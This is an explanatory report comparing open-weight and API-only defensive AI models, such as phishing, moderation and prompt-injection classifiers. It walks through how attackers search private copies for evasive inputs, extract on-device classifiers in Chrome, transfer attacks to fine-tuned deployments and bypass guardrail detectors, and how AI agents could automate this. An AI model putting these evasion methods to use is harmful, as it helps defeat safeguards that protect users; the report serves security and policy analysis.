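# Open-weight and API-only defensive AI models: how far attackers can rehearse against each

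## What defensive models do and who can get at them

A defensive model is an artificial intelligence (AI) system built to detect, block or repair something harmful. Mail services use such models to catch phishing, messages that impersonate a bank or an employer to steal passwords. Antivirus products use them to scan files, social platforms use them to catch abusive posts, and software teams use them to check code for faults. Companies that offer chatbots use them against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the chatbot will process. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download and run it. Others keep the weights on their own servers and answer queries through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends requests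 to another.

The choice between open weights and API-only access matters to attackers because it affects how they can rehearse. To rehearse is to test an attack against a defence, or a copy of it, before using the attack on a real target. Publishing the weights gives every attacker a copy to practise on in private. It also gives a copy to organisations that had no defence before and to researchers looking for flaws, so the net effect on successful attacks is hard to predict.

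### From input to decision

Most models that detect harm are classifiers, which take an input, such as an email, and score how likely it is to be harmful. Whoever runs the classifier picks a threshold, and the software flags any input that scores above it.

Shieldstral, a small classifier from the French company Mistral, shows where a score comes from. The user supplies some content and a yes/no question about it, such as whether the content promotes violence. The model computes one raw number for "yes" and another for "no", and a standard formula turns the pair into a score between 0 and 1:

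score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

The score is 0.5 if the raw numbers for "yes" and "no" are equal, and about 0.88 if "yes" gets 2 and "no" gets 0. The sample code on Mistral's documentation page, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, flags anything above 0.5 unless the user sets a different threshold.

Suppose a classifier scores ten emails. The four phishing emails score 0.95, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.30, and the six harmless ones score 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02.

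| Threshold | Phishing caught | Phishing missed | Harmless mail flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold catches more phishing but also flags more harmless mail. No threshold classifies all ten emails correctly, because one harmless email scores higher than two of the phishing emails, and only a better model could fix that. In practice, harmless mail vastly outnumbers phishing. An office that receives 10,000 harmless emails a day and wrongly flags one in six of them has about 1,700 false alarms, so it will probably raise the threshold and accept some misses. Sometimes no threshold gives a good balance, as LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* found for Shieldstral on one set of biology requests.

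An evasive input is a harmful input that a defensive model passes as harmless. If an attacker rewords the phishing email that scored 0.55 until it scores 0.45, it will pass where the threshold is 0.50 but not where it is 0.25. An attacker who can see scores but does not know the target's threshold therefore has a reason to keep rewording until the score is much lower. The most valuable find is a universal evasive input, a single alteration that makes many different harmful inputs pass, because the attacker can reuse it without searching again.

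A flag need not determine what happens next. OpenAI advises developers to use the scores from its moderation service as signals for their own policy rather than to block content automatically. A developer might hide the content, send it to a human reviewer or act against the account that posted it. A deployment is one organisation's working installation of a defensive model, with its own settings and surrounding checks, so two deployments of the same model can treat the same input differently.

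### What an attacker can know

An attacker with white-box access can see a model's parameters, or weights, while one with black-box access sees only its answers. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines white-box access more narrowly in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its white-box attackers know everything about the system, including the training data, and attackers who have the parameters but not the data fall into an intermediate "gray-box" class. The difference is usually small for evasion, because the standard white-box methods calculate how each change to an input would change the model's score, which requires the parameters but not the training data.

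Black-box access also varies in how much of the model's output the attacker sees. NIST separates attacks that use the model's scores from attacks that use only its final decisions. In the email example, an attacker who sees the score fall from 0.55 to 0.52 knows that the last edit helped, while one who sees only "blocked" both times learns much less.

An attacker without a model's parameters can train or borrow a surrogate, which is a model that imitates the target. The attacker uses white-box methods to find inputs that work against the surrogate, then tries them on the target. An input transfers when it was found on one model and also works against another model or deployment. According to NIST, one partial explanation for transfer is that separately trained models often learn overlapping boundaries between harmful and harmless inputs. Keeping weights secret therefore denies attackers the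 exact model, but they can still practise on a surrogate.

### Open weights: gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. OpenAI released two such models for classifying content on 29 October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes them as a research preview. Their Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, modify and deploy them. The smaller model has 21 billion parameters. The larger has 117 billion and, according to OpenAI's download page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, fits on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU).

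Unlike a traditional classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as an input every time it runs, together with the content to judge. To build a traditional classifier, a company writes a policy, people label thousands of examples under it, and the company trains the classifier on those labels. The classifier has to infer the policy from the examples, so changing the policy means training it again.

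OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) tells the deployer to put the policy in the system message, the part of the prompt that the operator controls, and the content to be classified in the user message. The model first reasons in writing about how the policy applies, then gives its verdict in the form the policy specifies, such as a 0 or 1, or a short record of the rule broken and the reasons. OpenAI recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and short examples close to the boundary. Early testing suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words) work best, although the model can give reasonable results with policies of around 10,000 tokens.

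OpenAI's sample spam policy allows a welcome guide sent to a new subscriber, counts an unsolicited advertisement for a course as spam, and puts a fake account warning that asks for a password in the most severe class, for escalation. A gaming forum could give the same model a policy about posts that discuss cheating, and the model would sort posts by that rule without retraining. When the output is 0 or 1, the deployer has no numerical threshold to adjust and changes what counts as a violation by rewriting the policy.

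An attacker who downloads gpt-oss-safeguard gets every parameter and can read the full reasoning behind each verdict. The attacker can also use the parameters to calculate the probability the model gave to a 0 or a 1, so even a yes/no verdict comes with a score that can guide a search. The download does not include a particular deployer's policy or the other checks around the model. Such checks are likely, because OpenAI says the model is slow and costly to run on everything and recommends that smaller classifiers first select what to send to it. OpenAI also says that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. The public model differs from Safety Reasoner, the tool OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports scores of 46.3% for the larger public model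 and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner on an internal test that counts an answer as correct only if it is right under several policies at once.

The policy is sometimes public too. In March 2026, OpenAI released teen safety policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). If a developer uses one of them unchanged, both the model and the policy are public, and an attacker can reproduce that part of the deployment exactly.

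Mistral published Shieldstral on 4 August 2026, also under Apache 2.0. According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), it has 3 billion parameters, handles images as well as text and runs on one GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory, so a good home computer can run it. Each request has a field for context and strictness, a field for the yes/no question and a field for the content. The deployer's question, strictness and threshold stay private unless the deployer reveals them. Mistral warns that adversarial or obfuscated inputs, such as encoded text, can make the model less reliable.

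With either model, the attacker can use offline search, which means rehearsing on their own hardware, where neither the defender nor anyone else sees the attempts. Only the attacker's computing budget limits the number of tries.

### Closed models on the customer's machine

Some companies keep a model unpublished but ship it inside a product that runs on the customer's computer. An installed closed model like this gives a level of access between open weights and an API. One example is the scareware blocker in Microsoft's Edge browser. Scareware is a web page that fills the screen with false virus warnings, often with loud alarms, to frighten people into calling a fake support line or installing harmful software. Microsoft announced in *Protecting more Edge users with expanded Scareware blocker availability and real-time protection* (31 October 2025) that the blocker was now on by default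 on most Windows and Mac devices. A computer-vision model on the device examines full-screen pages. According to Microsoft, when the blocker suspects a scam, Edge leaves full-screen mode, stops the sound and shows a warning, and the user can close the page or continue.

An ordinary user sees only the decision, not a score, which is the more restrictive kind of black-box access. But the browser runs the model on the user's machine, so a skilled attacker can try to extract it. Researchers have reverse-engineered the phishing classifier in Google's Chrome browser this way. The secrecy of an installed model therefore depends on how much work extraction takes, and attackers need to do that work only once per version.

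An attacker can open test pages in an ordinary copy of Edge for free, as often as they like. Whether Microsoft can observe these tests depends on a setting. From November 2025, Edge 142 included a sensor that can notify SmartScreen, Microsoft's service for blocking known malicious sites, whenever Edge's scareware blocker detects a suspicious page. Microsoft left the sensor off by default at launch but planned to turn it on later for people who use SmartScreen. The sensor never runs in Edge's private browsing mode, and Microsoft's *Scareware blocker*, a later help page, has instructions for stopping the sharing. Someone rehearsing an attack is the person most likely to follow them. Even when the sensor is on, it reports only pages that the model catches, so Microsoft may learn of the attacker's failed drafts but gets no report from the sensor about the page that finally gets past the model.

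### Hosted models

A hosted, or API-only, model runs only on its provider's servers, and outsiders reach it by sending queries. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), issued on 2 June, describes the model behind the company's moderation service for text and images. For each input, the service returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each of 13 categories, such as harassment or self-harm. An attacker with an account therefore has black-box access with scores, the more informative kind, even though OpenAI has not released the weights.

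The service is free, but OpenAI lists free-tier limits of 250 requests a minute, 5,000 requests a day and 10,000 tokens a minute. With messages of 100 tokens, a user reaches the token limit first. It allows 100 messages a minute, so the user would reach the daily request limit in 50 minutes. The limits rise for customers who spend more.

OpenAI probably cannot review the texts an attacker has tested on its moderation endpoint. By default it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days on most of its API, but its retention table shows none for this endpoint. Developers can also request moderation scores together with a chatbot's reply, and those requests go through endpoints where OpenAI does keep logs for 30 days. Even without logged texts, OpenAI could notice an account with an unusual volume of traffic, because it has to count queries to enforce its limits.

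Other hosted classifiers sit inside a larger service and have no public endpoint of their own, so an attacker sees much less. LatchBio tested chatbots from several large providers and could not tell which safeguard had caused a refusal, because every refusal looked the same. Queries that the defence flags as harmful may also lead to throttling, review or a ban. OpenAI suggests that developers who use its moderation scores consider intervening with accounts that submit flagged content. "Hosted" therefore covers both a free scoring service with no abuse log and a guarded system that can shut out a suspicious user, which differ greatly in how far an attacker can rehearse.

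### The question

Does publishing the weights of a defensive model raise the number of attacks that get through, once one counts everything else that publication changes?

An open-weight model is fairly compared with the same model kept on its provider's servers, where attackers would still send queries and train surrogates. The comparison has to cover every organisation the attackers might target, including those that could not use the hosted version because it is too expensive or because they may not send their data elsewhere. It also has to account for the exposure window, the time from an evasive input's first use until deployments are corrected against it, because a flaw does more damage the longer it lasts.

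Publishing a defensive model's weights can raise or lower the total number of successful attacks, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a hosted filter protects 1,000 organisations, and 20 attacks a year get through at each. Another 500 organisations cannot use it and suffer 100 each, so the total is 70,000. The provider then publishes the weights, all 500 install the filter, and easier rehearsal raises the figure to 30 at each of the 1,500 organisations. The total falls to 45,000, although the original customers are all worse off. If easier rehearsal had raised the figure to 60, the total would have risen to 90,000. The break-even point is about 47 attacks per organisation, so the outcome depends largely on how much a private copy helps an attacker and how many organisations would otherwise have no defence.

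## How an attacker searches a private copy of a model

An attacker who has downloaded a defensive model usually starts with something the model catches, such as a phishing page, and looks for a version it won't flag. Most changes either leave the model's suspicion score where it was or lower it but spoil the attack, for example by making a fake bank page look nothing like the bank's. The attacker searches offline for the few changes that lower the score and leave the attack intact.

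### The search as an optimisation problem

Call the original input x and an altered version x′. The model gives the altered version a score, s(x′), and the deployment flags it if the score is above a threshold, τ. If A(x) is the set of all versions that still do their job, the attacker's problem is:

minimise s(x′) over all x′ in A(x), stopping once s(x′) < τ

Defining the set A(x) is often the hard part. Researchers who work on images usually allow any version in which no pixel value changes by more than a small amount, ε, because people are unlikely to notice. Other attacks have no such simple rule, since altered malware still has to run and an altered phishing email still has to persuade its reader. The attacker can use only edits that never break the attack, or test each promising candidate afterwards, which is slower.

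With white-box access, the attacker can use gradients. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input, and each slope gives the amount by which the output would change if that number rose slightly. A computer can calculate the whole list in about the time it takes to run the model a few times. The best-known method is projected gradient descent, for which Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, give a rule that comes to this in simpler notation:

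x_next = Clip(x_now + α · sign(gradient of L))

L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. For a phishing page, raising the loss lowers the phishing score. The sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative, α is the size of the step, and Clip keeps each number within ε of its original value. The attacker starts from a slightly randomised copy of the input and applies the rule repeatedly until the score falls below the threshold or stops falling.

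Suppose an image scores 0.55 and must score below 0.50 to pass. Inside the model, its score corresponds to a raw total of 0.20, which the attacker must bring below 0. For simplicity, assume the image consists of three numbers, with slopes of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.05 on the raw total. Each number may move by at most 0.5, in steps of 0.25. The first step lowers the first and third numbers and raises the second, which takes 0.14 off the total and brings the score to 0.52. A second step brings the score to 0.48, so the image passes, but every number has now reached its limit. If the threshold had been 0.25, this search would have failed, and the attacker would have needed larger, more noticeable changes. In a real model the slopes shift as the input changes, so the attacker recalculates them at every step.

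An attacker who can see scores but not gradients could estimate the gradients by slightly changing one input number at a time and rerunning the model. A colour image of 48 by 48 pixels contains 6,912 numbers, so a single step would take nearly 7,000 runs. Better methods include Square Attack, which Eykholt and colleagues describe. It makes random changes in square patches and uses the scores to guide the search. Attackers who see only a verdict adjust the input and watch whether the verdict changes. All these methods need many tries, but on a private copy each try takes only computing time.

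Even attackers who have the weights need some trial and error to alter text, because a word can't be changed by a small amount. They can use gradients to estimate which words matter most, but they then have to try replacements and check the scores.

Eykholt and colleagues think researchers too readily assume that attackers have free access to the target model. They cite a published attack on a model that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attack assumes that a doctor or nurse has full access to the model, but such a system would normally belong to the IT department, and a request to use it would itself look odd. This objection does not apply when the model is open-weight.

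They also object that the attacker needs to know too much about the hospital, an objection that applies to open-weight models as well. The model evaluates a week of accesses together, about 82,500 on average. When the attacker had the whole log, the attack succeeded for 77% of the accesses the attacker wanted to hide and all of the extra accesses made to cover them. With only part of the log, the figures fell to 70% and 25%. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor working every day would observe only about 140 accesses in a week, far fewer than even the partial log contained. A private copy of a model is less useful to an attacker when the model's output depends on other data that the attacker cannot see.

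### One alteration for many attacks

The search so far produces one altered input. To find a universal evasive input, the attacker looks for a single alteration, δ, that works on a whole sample of harmful inputs x₁, x₂ and so on:

minimise the average of s(xᵢ + δ) over the sample

Here xᵢ + δ is the harmful input xᵢ with the alteration δ applied. The attacker then tries δ on harmful inputs that were not in the sample. If most of them get past the model, δ will probably also work on attacks that nobody has written yet.

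An attacker can save computing time by finding a universal alteration, one that works on many phishing pages, instead of searching separately for each page. If each of 10,000 pages needs its own ten-minute search, one computer will take 69 days. A universal alteration could take 100 times as long to find as an alteration for a single page and still be ready in 17 hours. The attacker can also sell it to people who could not have run the search themselves.

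All attacks that use a universal alteration have a part in common, so a defender who spots that part may be able to stop them all with a simple rule. Separately altered pages are harder to block with one rule.

### Cost per target

A single result may also work on many deployments. For the attacker, what matters is:

cost per target = cost of the search / number of deployments on which the result works

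Suppose a search costs $20,000, mostly in skilled labour. If the result works on only four deployments, the search costs $5,000 per target, which few criminals would pay to send a phishing email. If it works on 1,000 deployments, the search adds only $20 per target to the attacker's other expenses, such as hosting the page and sending the messages.

The number of deployments that an attack found on a private copy will work against depends on how much their settings and surrounding checks differ. Google's Chrome browser is close to the attacker's best case, because a huge number of people run the same phishing classifier with the same thresholds. The classifier is a closed model installed on users' devices, but researchers have twice extracted enough of it to search it as if Google had published it.

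### Chrome's classifier in 2016

Browsers have long blocked phishing pages by checking addresses against a blocklist, which misses pages too new to be on it. Chrome therefore also ran a small classifier on the user's machine. In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), Liang, Su and colleagues at Renmin University of China worked out how the classifier scored a page, at a time when Chrome had more than a billion users.

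The classifier had 2,130 weighted rules. All but one referred to one to four features of the page, such as a word in its text, a property of its address or an element of its structure. Chrome multiplied the feature values in each rule by the rule's weight and added the results to get a raw total. It then turned the total into a score using the formula Shieldstral uses, with the raw number for "no" fixed at 0.

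A positive weight counted towards phishing and a negative one against it. A page that fully matched only the two rules weighted 2.52 and −1.27 would have had a total of 1.25 and a score of 0.78, above the threshold of 0.50.

Google had tried to hide the features by storing them as hashes. A hash is a scrambled version of a piece of text that is hard to turn back into the original, but anyone can hash a guess and check for a match. Liang and colleagues hashed large collections of text and recovered 815 of the 1,009 features within about a dozen hours. That gave them 1,807 of the rules (84.8%) in full and parts of another 196.

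The researchers then ran two tests on 100 real phishing pages. In one they added features that the classifier associated with legitimate pages, and in the other they removed features that it associated with phishing. All 100 pages evaded the classifier in both tests, in what was then the latest version of Chrome. The pages needed few changes. When the researchers added words, for example, they needed between one and 17, with an average of 3.7. An attacker can make such words invisible to visitors.

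Adding six words to a page that imitated Chase Bank's login page lowered its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784. In the formula, the total fell from 6.6 to −1.0, a drop of about 7.5. Because the classifier added up its rules, the same words should have lowered the total by a similar amount on almost any page that did not already contain them. That would be enough to pass any such page with an original score below about 0.9995. The model's design clearly left it open to something close to a universal evasive input, although Liang and colleagues chose the features separately for each page, and rules that combined several features would have made the effect vary.

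When a page scored 0.50 or higher, Chrome sent its address to Safe Browsing, a service on Google's servers that identifies dangerous sites, and blocked the page only if the service confirmed that it was phishing. This second check protected legitimate sites from false alarms. It did little against an attacker who had beaten the local classifier, because Chrome did not send the addresses of pages that scored below 0.50.

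Liang and colleagues considered making the classifier closed-source or obfuscating its code. They expected either measure to make extraction harder but not to prevent it, since attackers can always watch the program run on a machine they control.

### The redesigned classifier in 2023

Google later added a second classifier that classified pages by their appearance. Chrome took a screenshot, shrank it to 48 by 48 pixels, enlarged it to 224 by 224 and passed it to a neural network. The network produced 19 scores, one for "harmless" and 18 for types of phishing, each with its own threshold. Google had hashed the labels, but the 18 types probably corresponded to commonly imitated companies such as Microsoft and Netflix. The model took up about 3 megabytes.

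Some of the same Renmin researchers tested it in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (Miao, Feng and colleagues, 2023). The paper deliberately leaves out sensitive details of the method but outlines the main work. The researchers first had to find the model among tens of millions of lines of code and copy it out of a running browser. Google had shipped the model in a compact format that can classify images but cannot calculate gradients, so they rebuilt it in a format that can. The rebuilt version correctly classified all 20 pages they tested, as did the original.

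They could then search for changes to the 48-by-48 image that would bring the phishing scores below their thresholds. Because an attack needs a working web page, they next calculated how to change the full-size screenshot so that Chrome would shrink it to the altered thumbnail. They then built a page that looked like the changed screenshot and still accepted clicks and typing.

The researchers collected 135 real phishing pages that the image classifier caught. After they altered the pages, all 135 got past it. For 20 of them, the researchers also had to get past the older classifier, and the 2016 method still worked. The calculations took an average of 10.7 minutes per page on a processor without a graphics card, so one computer could process all 135 pages in about 24 hours. The search took only a minute and a half of that time per page, and most of the rest went to applying the changes at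 full size.

People had trouble seeing the alterations. Miao and colleagues showed pages to 23 computer science students for five seconds each and asked them to point out anything abnormal. The students located an alteration in 34% of answers about altered pages and wrongly reported one in 33% of answers about the originals. Ordinary users would probably do worse, because nobody would have told them to look.

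The 100% figure comes from pages that the researchers hosted on their own machine and tested in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built, which they modified to check local pages. They did not test whether the pages would have survived on the open web, where a page can be blocklisted regardless of its appearance. They also started only with pages that the classifier caught, and at that time Chrome missed many phishing pages that nobody had tailored to it. Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, studied Chrome from 2019 to 2023 and found that even the last version of the older, text-based classifier detected only 14% of a sample of known phishing pages. A private copy helps an attacker most when the model catches most phishing pages; against that classifier alone, a perfect search would have raised the share of pages that passed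 only from 86% to 100%.

Some evasions did not require the weights. When Pourmohamad and colleagues visited 300 phishing pages in May 2020, Chrome never ran the classifier on 34% of them, in some cases because the model failed to load. They also found that Chrome stopped without classifying a page if extracting its features took more than half a second, and they confirmed that an attacker could exploit this limit. This evasion works for almost any page, whatever score the page would have received. The limit was in Chromium's public source code, so keeping the weights secret would not have hidden it.

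Pourmohamad and colleagues noticed that, from September 2020, Chrome downloaded the text-based classifier's threshold from Google together with the model. Google changed the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, then to 0.2, and later back to 0.5. Anyone with a copy of the browser therefore had the exact threshold in use, which someone who downloads an open-weight model such as Shieldstral does not get.

The server-side check remained in place after the redesign. Miao and colleagues write that Google had to confirm a suspected phishing page before Chrome blocked it. Pourmohamad and colleagues give differing accounts of the order, including one in which Chrome shows a warning immediately while reporting the page. In either case, the classifier reported a page to Google only if it suspected phishing, so an attacker who evaded the classifier also avoided the report.

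### Simple defences against the altered pages

Miao and colleagues also tried two simple ways to repair the image classifier. In one, they trained it further on 50 of the altered pages, and it then caught all of the other 85. In the other, they blurred the screenshots slightly before classification, without retraining the classifier. Blurring removes much of the fine noise that the search adds, and the classifier caught 92 of the 135 pages, or 68%.

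These results are encouraging, but the researchers made the altered pages to beat the original classifier. An attacker who obtained the repaired version could search it for pages that get through, and the tests do not show how much longer that would take. Blurring could also change how the classifier treats harmless pages. Miao and colleagues expected attackers to adapt and recommended that Google retrain the classifier regularly.

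### Chrome in 2025 and 2026

Both studies describe versions of Chrome that Google has since changed. In May 2025, Google added a language model to the browser's defences. According to *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025), Chrome 137 ran Gemini Nano, a small version of Google's Gemini model, on the user's own device. When a page showed certain warning signs, such as trying to take control of the keyboard, Chrome used Gemini Nano to extract signals from the page's contents, including the page's purpose. For users who had chosen Enhanced Protection, an optional security setting, Chrome sent these signals to Safe Browsing, which combined them with other information about the site and made the final decision.

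This design made a complete rehearsal harder because an attacker could study the warning signs and test how Gemini Nano described a page, but could not copy the part of the system that made the decision. The language model also created new weaknesses. Bawa and colleagues named prompt injection and attacks on the timing of the check as possible exploits.

Google had practical reasons to run the model on the device. Scam sites can show one page to Google's automated visitors and another to real people, and a model in the browser examines the page the user gets. According to Bawa and colleagues, the average malicious site also exists for less than ten minutes. Such a short lifetime would not have stopped the attack in the 2023 study, even though the average calculation took longer, because an attacker can finish the search before the site goes up and reuse the altered page at a new address.

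Models on users' devices remain easy to experiment with. Chrome installs a 4.27-gigabyte AI model on suitable desktop computers, and TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* warns that any website with a secure connection can run it without asking the user and without a rate limit. An attacker could test inputs on such a model from a web page on their own computer, without reverse-engineering it.

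*Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google moved Chrome's Gemini scam check from the device to its own servers on 20 October 2026. Chrome can now send Google text from a page for analysis. Google wants to catch a wider range of scams this way, according to *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers* (Gangwar, 2026). Because the browser supplies the text, Google may still be able to examine pages that behave differently for its automated visitors, but it also receives more of what its users read.

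The change also means that attackers can no longer search the scam model offline. They can still open test pages in Chrome with Enhanced Protection on, but if a page triggers the check, Chrome may send the page's text to Google, so rehearsing against this part of Chrome is now more like rehearsing against a hosted model.

On the same day, Google added a milder warning to Chrome for sites that resemble known scams but are less certain to be dangerous. Until then, Chrome had shown only a full-page red warning for sites it classified as dangerous. An attacker who alters a page just enough to avoid the red warning may now get the milder one. Rijo notes that Google has not published the thresholds for either warning.

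### Searches run by AI agents

The 2023 attack on Chrome needed little computing but a lot of engineering. Miao and colleagues timed only the computing, so the engineering time is unknown, but it was surely longer. They had to find the model, rebuild it and invent a way to turn an altered thumbnail into a working page. This is largely programming with a clear test of success at each stage, so it suits AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. An agent with a private copy of a model can write a search program, run it, look at the scores and revise its approach.

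Agents could also help with text-based attacks. An agent can rewrite a phishing email in many ways, discard the versions that no longer sound convincing and score the rest. It would be judging whether an altered input still does its job, which is the part of the search that a formula handles worst.

The effect on cost depends on how many deployments share the same weakness. Suppose an agent could do the $20,000 search from the earlier example for $500 (both figures are invented).

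| Deployments on which the result works | Cost per target, search by people | Cost per target, search by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $5,000 | $125 |
| 1,000 | $20 | $0.50 |

An attacker who expects to make $1,000 from each target would need 20 targets to cover the cost of the search by people, but only one to cover the cost of the agent's search. Automation would therefore make little difference to a browser with billions of users, where the cost per user was already close to zero. It would matter much more to an organisation with an unusual defence, such as a classifier shared with only a few others, because until now attackers have had little reason to spend weeks studying it.

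Defenders can also use agents to search their own model before release, then train it on whatever the agents find. In the 2023 test, 50 altered pages were enough to repair the classifier against that attack. But if the defender publishes the repaired model, the attacker can point an agent at it the same day. In the past, redesigning a model forced attackers to pay for much of the engineering again, as happened when Google moved from text to screenshots. If agents do that engineering cheaply, each redesign will probably delay attackers for less time.

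## Whether an input that beats the public copy beats every deployment

An attacker who finds an evasive input on a private copy of a model knows only that the copy misses it. An organisation that uses the model may run another version, may have fine-tuned it (trained it further on its own data), or may use a different threshold or written policy. It may also change inputs before the model receives them (preprocessing) or run other checks that catch what the model misses. Each of these differences can make an evasive input fail, but some protect much better than others, and an attacker who expects a difference can often prepare for it.

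### The gain from rehearsal

Let m be the chance that a deployment misses an unrehearsed attack, and s the chance that it misses an attack already known to pass the public copy. Rehearsal then multiplies the attacker's chance of success by:

gain = s / m

Suppose a deployment misses 2% of unrehearsed phishing emails and 60% of rehearsed ones that pass the public copy. Rehearsal then makes an email 30 times as likely to get through. If the deployment missed 50% of unrehearsed emails instead, rehearsal would make an email only 1.2 times as likely to get through, because half would already get through without it.

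If the attacker sends one rehearsed email to N deployments, about N × s of them will miss it. The value of m makes no difference to that number, as these invented figures for 1,000 deployments show:

| m | s | Gain | Deployments that miss an unrehearsed email | Deployments that miss a rehearsed email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 30 | 20 | 600 |
| 1% | 60% | 60 | 10 | 600 |
| 2% | 30% | 15 | 20 | 300 |

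A better model that halves m halves the number of ordinary attacks that get through. It does nothing against a rehearsed attack if s stays the same and the attacker can still find an input that beats the new public copy. Defenders have to lower s to stop many deployments from failing together.

The 600 is an average, and the spread around it matters too. Suppose the 1,000 deployments were identical to each other but different from the public copy. Six in ten rehearsed emails would then get past all of them, and the rest would get past none. An attacker could try a few emails on one deployment, then send one that worked to the other 999.

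### Gmail and a public file-type model

An input that beats the public copy offline is most likely to work on a deployment that runs the same weights unchanged. Gmail ran the unchanged public weights of Magika, Google's open model for identifying file types. It used the model to help choose which specialised malware scanner should examine an attachment, so a misidentified file could go to the wrong scanner.

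In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) used the public copy to search for small changes to files that would cause such mistakes. They tested seven common file types and changed only parts of each file that its format leaves free. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases. With Gmail's permission, the researchers, who worked at Google, then sent an altered malicious PDF to their own account, and Gmail delivered it.

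Magika was only one part of Gmail's defence. Gmail also checks attachments for signs of known malware, so the researchers picked a PDF that popular antivirus products did not yet detect. Gmail appeared to send any file with a .pdf extension to the PDF scanner however Magika classified it, so their file had to arrive without the extension, which makes a recipient less likely to open it. The 90% figure is only the rate at which Magika misidentified files. The researchers showed that evading Gmail as a whole was possible but did not measure how often it would work, and the success rate was probably well below 90%.

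### New versions and fine-tuned models

Nasr and colleagues also tested how well their inputs would work if Gmail ran a different model from the public one. They trained new copies of Magika on similar data, each from a different random starting point. Inputs with 10 changed bytes that fooled one copy fooled another 35% of the time, compared with about 90% when the attacker had the exact model.

Retraining helps, but a 35% success rate is still good for an attacker. If the results were independent, an attacker who sent three different altered files to the same target would get at least one through 73% of the time. An attacker can also train several substitute models and search for changes that fool all of them. Nasr and colleagues found that, with enough substitutes, this worked almost as well as having the target itself. Giving the private model a different internal design also reduced transfer,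 but a larger and more varied set of substitutes again restored some of it.

An update stops old evasive inputs from working only if it happens to fix the weakness they exploit, so an ordinary update may change much less or much more than retraining does. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) found in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* that one set of text alterations evaded the first version of an open prompt-injection detector 77% of the time on average, and the second version 20%. By contrast, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) found in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* that OpenAI's newer hosted moderation model was only slightly more robust than its predecessor to hate speech altered to avoid detection.

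Fine-tuning offers less protection than many organisations assume. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) examined speech recognition, where companies often fine-tune a public model for their own language and keep the result private. Using only the public model, the researchers made barely audible changes to recordings, then played them to fine-tuned versions of that model. Across four models and three languages, the average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. This rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken, so it can exceed 100%. The attack still worked on models fine-tuned with up to 1,000 hours of speech.

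This test was easier for the attacker than evading a defensive model would be, because any mistake in the transcript counted as a success, while someone attacking a phishing filter needs one particular mistake. Even so, the result shows that a fine-tuned model can keep most of the weaknesses of its public base. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026), a paper on models that classify brain recordings, calls this a shared upstream risk, because a flaw in one public model can affect many private systems built on it.

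Nafez and colleagues removed most of the problem by adding recordings that fooled the public model to the fine-tuning data, so the private model learned to transcribe them correctly. The average error rate under attack fell to 27.8%, while the rate on unaltered speech rose slightly, from 16.4% to 18.9%. An attacker who knew about this defence could train their own model the same way and search for recordings that fool it instead. In tests on three of the models in Polish and Portuguese, this brought the error rate back up to between 37% and 49%.

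Studies of chatbots that accept images or text also find that fine-tuning gives incomplete protection. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) found that images that beat a public model often fail after the model is fully fine-tuned, unless the attacker designs them to keep working. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that a public model's internal activity can help an attacker predict which attacks will still work after fine-tuning.

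Hardening the public model may even make the inputs that evade it more likely to evade other models. Developers harden a model by training it on altered inputs, as Miao and colleagues did when they repaired Chrome's image classifier. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 image models and found that inputs made on hardened models transferred to other models significantly better than inputs made on ordinary ones. This is probably because hardening removes the weaknesses specific to one model and leaves those that most models share. An attacker may therefore need longer to find an input that beats a hardened public copy, but s will be higher for the inputs that do.

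### Thresholds and written policies

A deployer who lowers the threshold will catch evasive inputs that scored just low enough to pass, but not inputs that the attacker kept altering until they scored far below any threshold a deployer could tolerate.

Tests of threshold changes have given opposite results. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), an alteration cut a detector's catch rate from 100% to zero at the default threshold, but the detector caught all the altered requests once the researchers set the threshold using harmless requests. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) tested an alteration that leaves abusive text easy for people to read. It cut detection to below 17% on all ten moderation systems, in every category of abuse. Adjusting the thresholds gave little protection and made the systems less accurate on ordinary text. A new threshold can catch altered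 inputs only if they still score higher than most harmless ones, and a deployer can't know whether this holds for an alteration nobody has seen.

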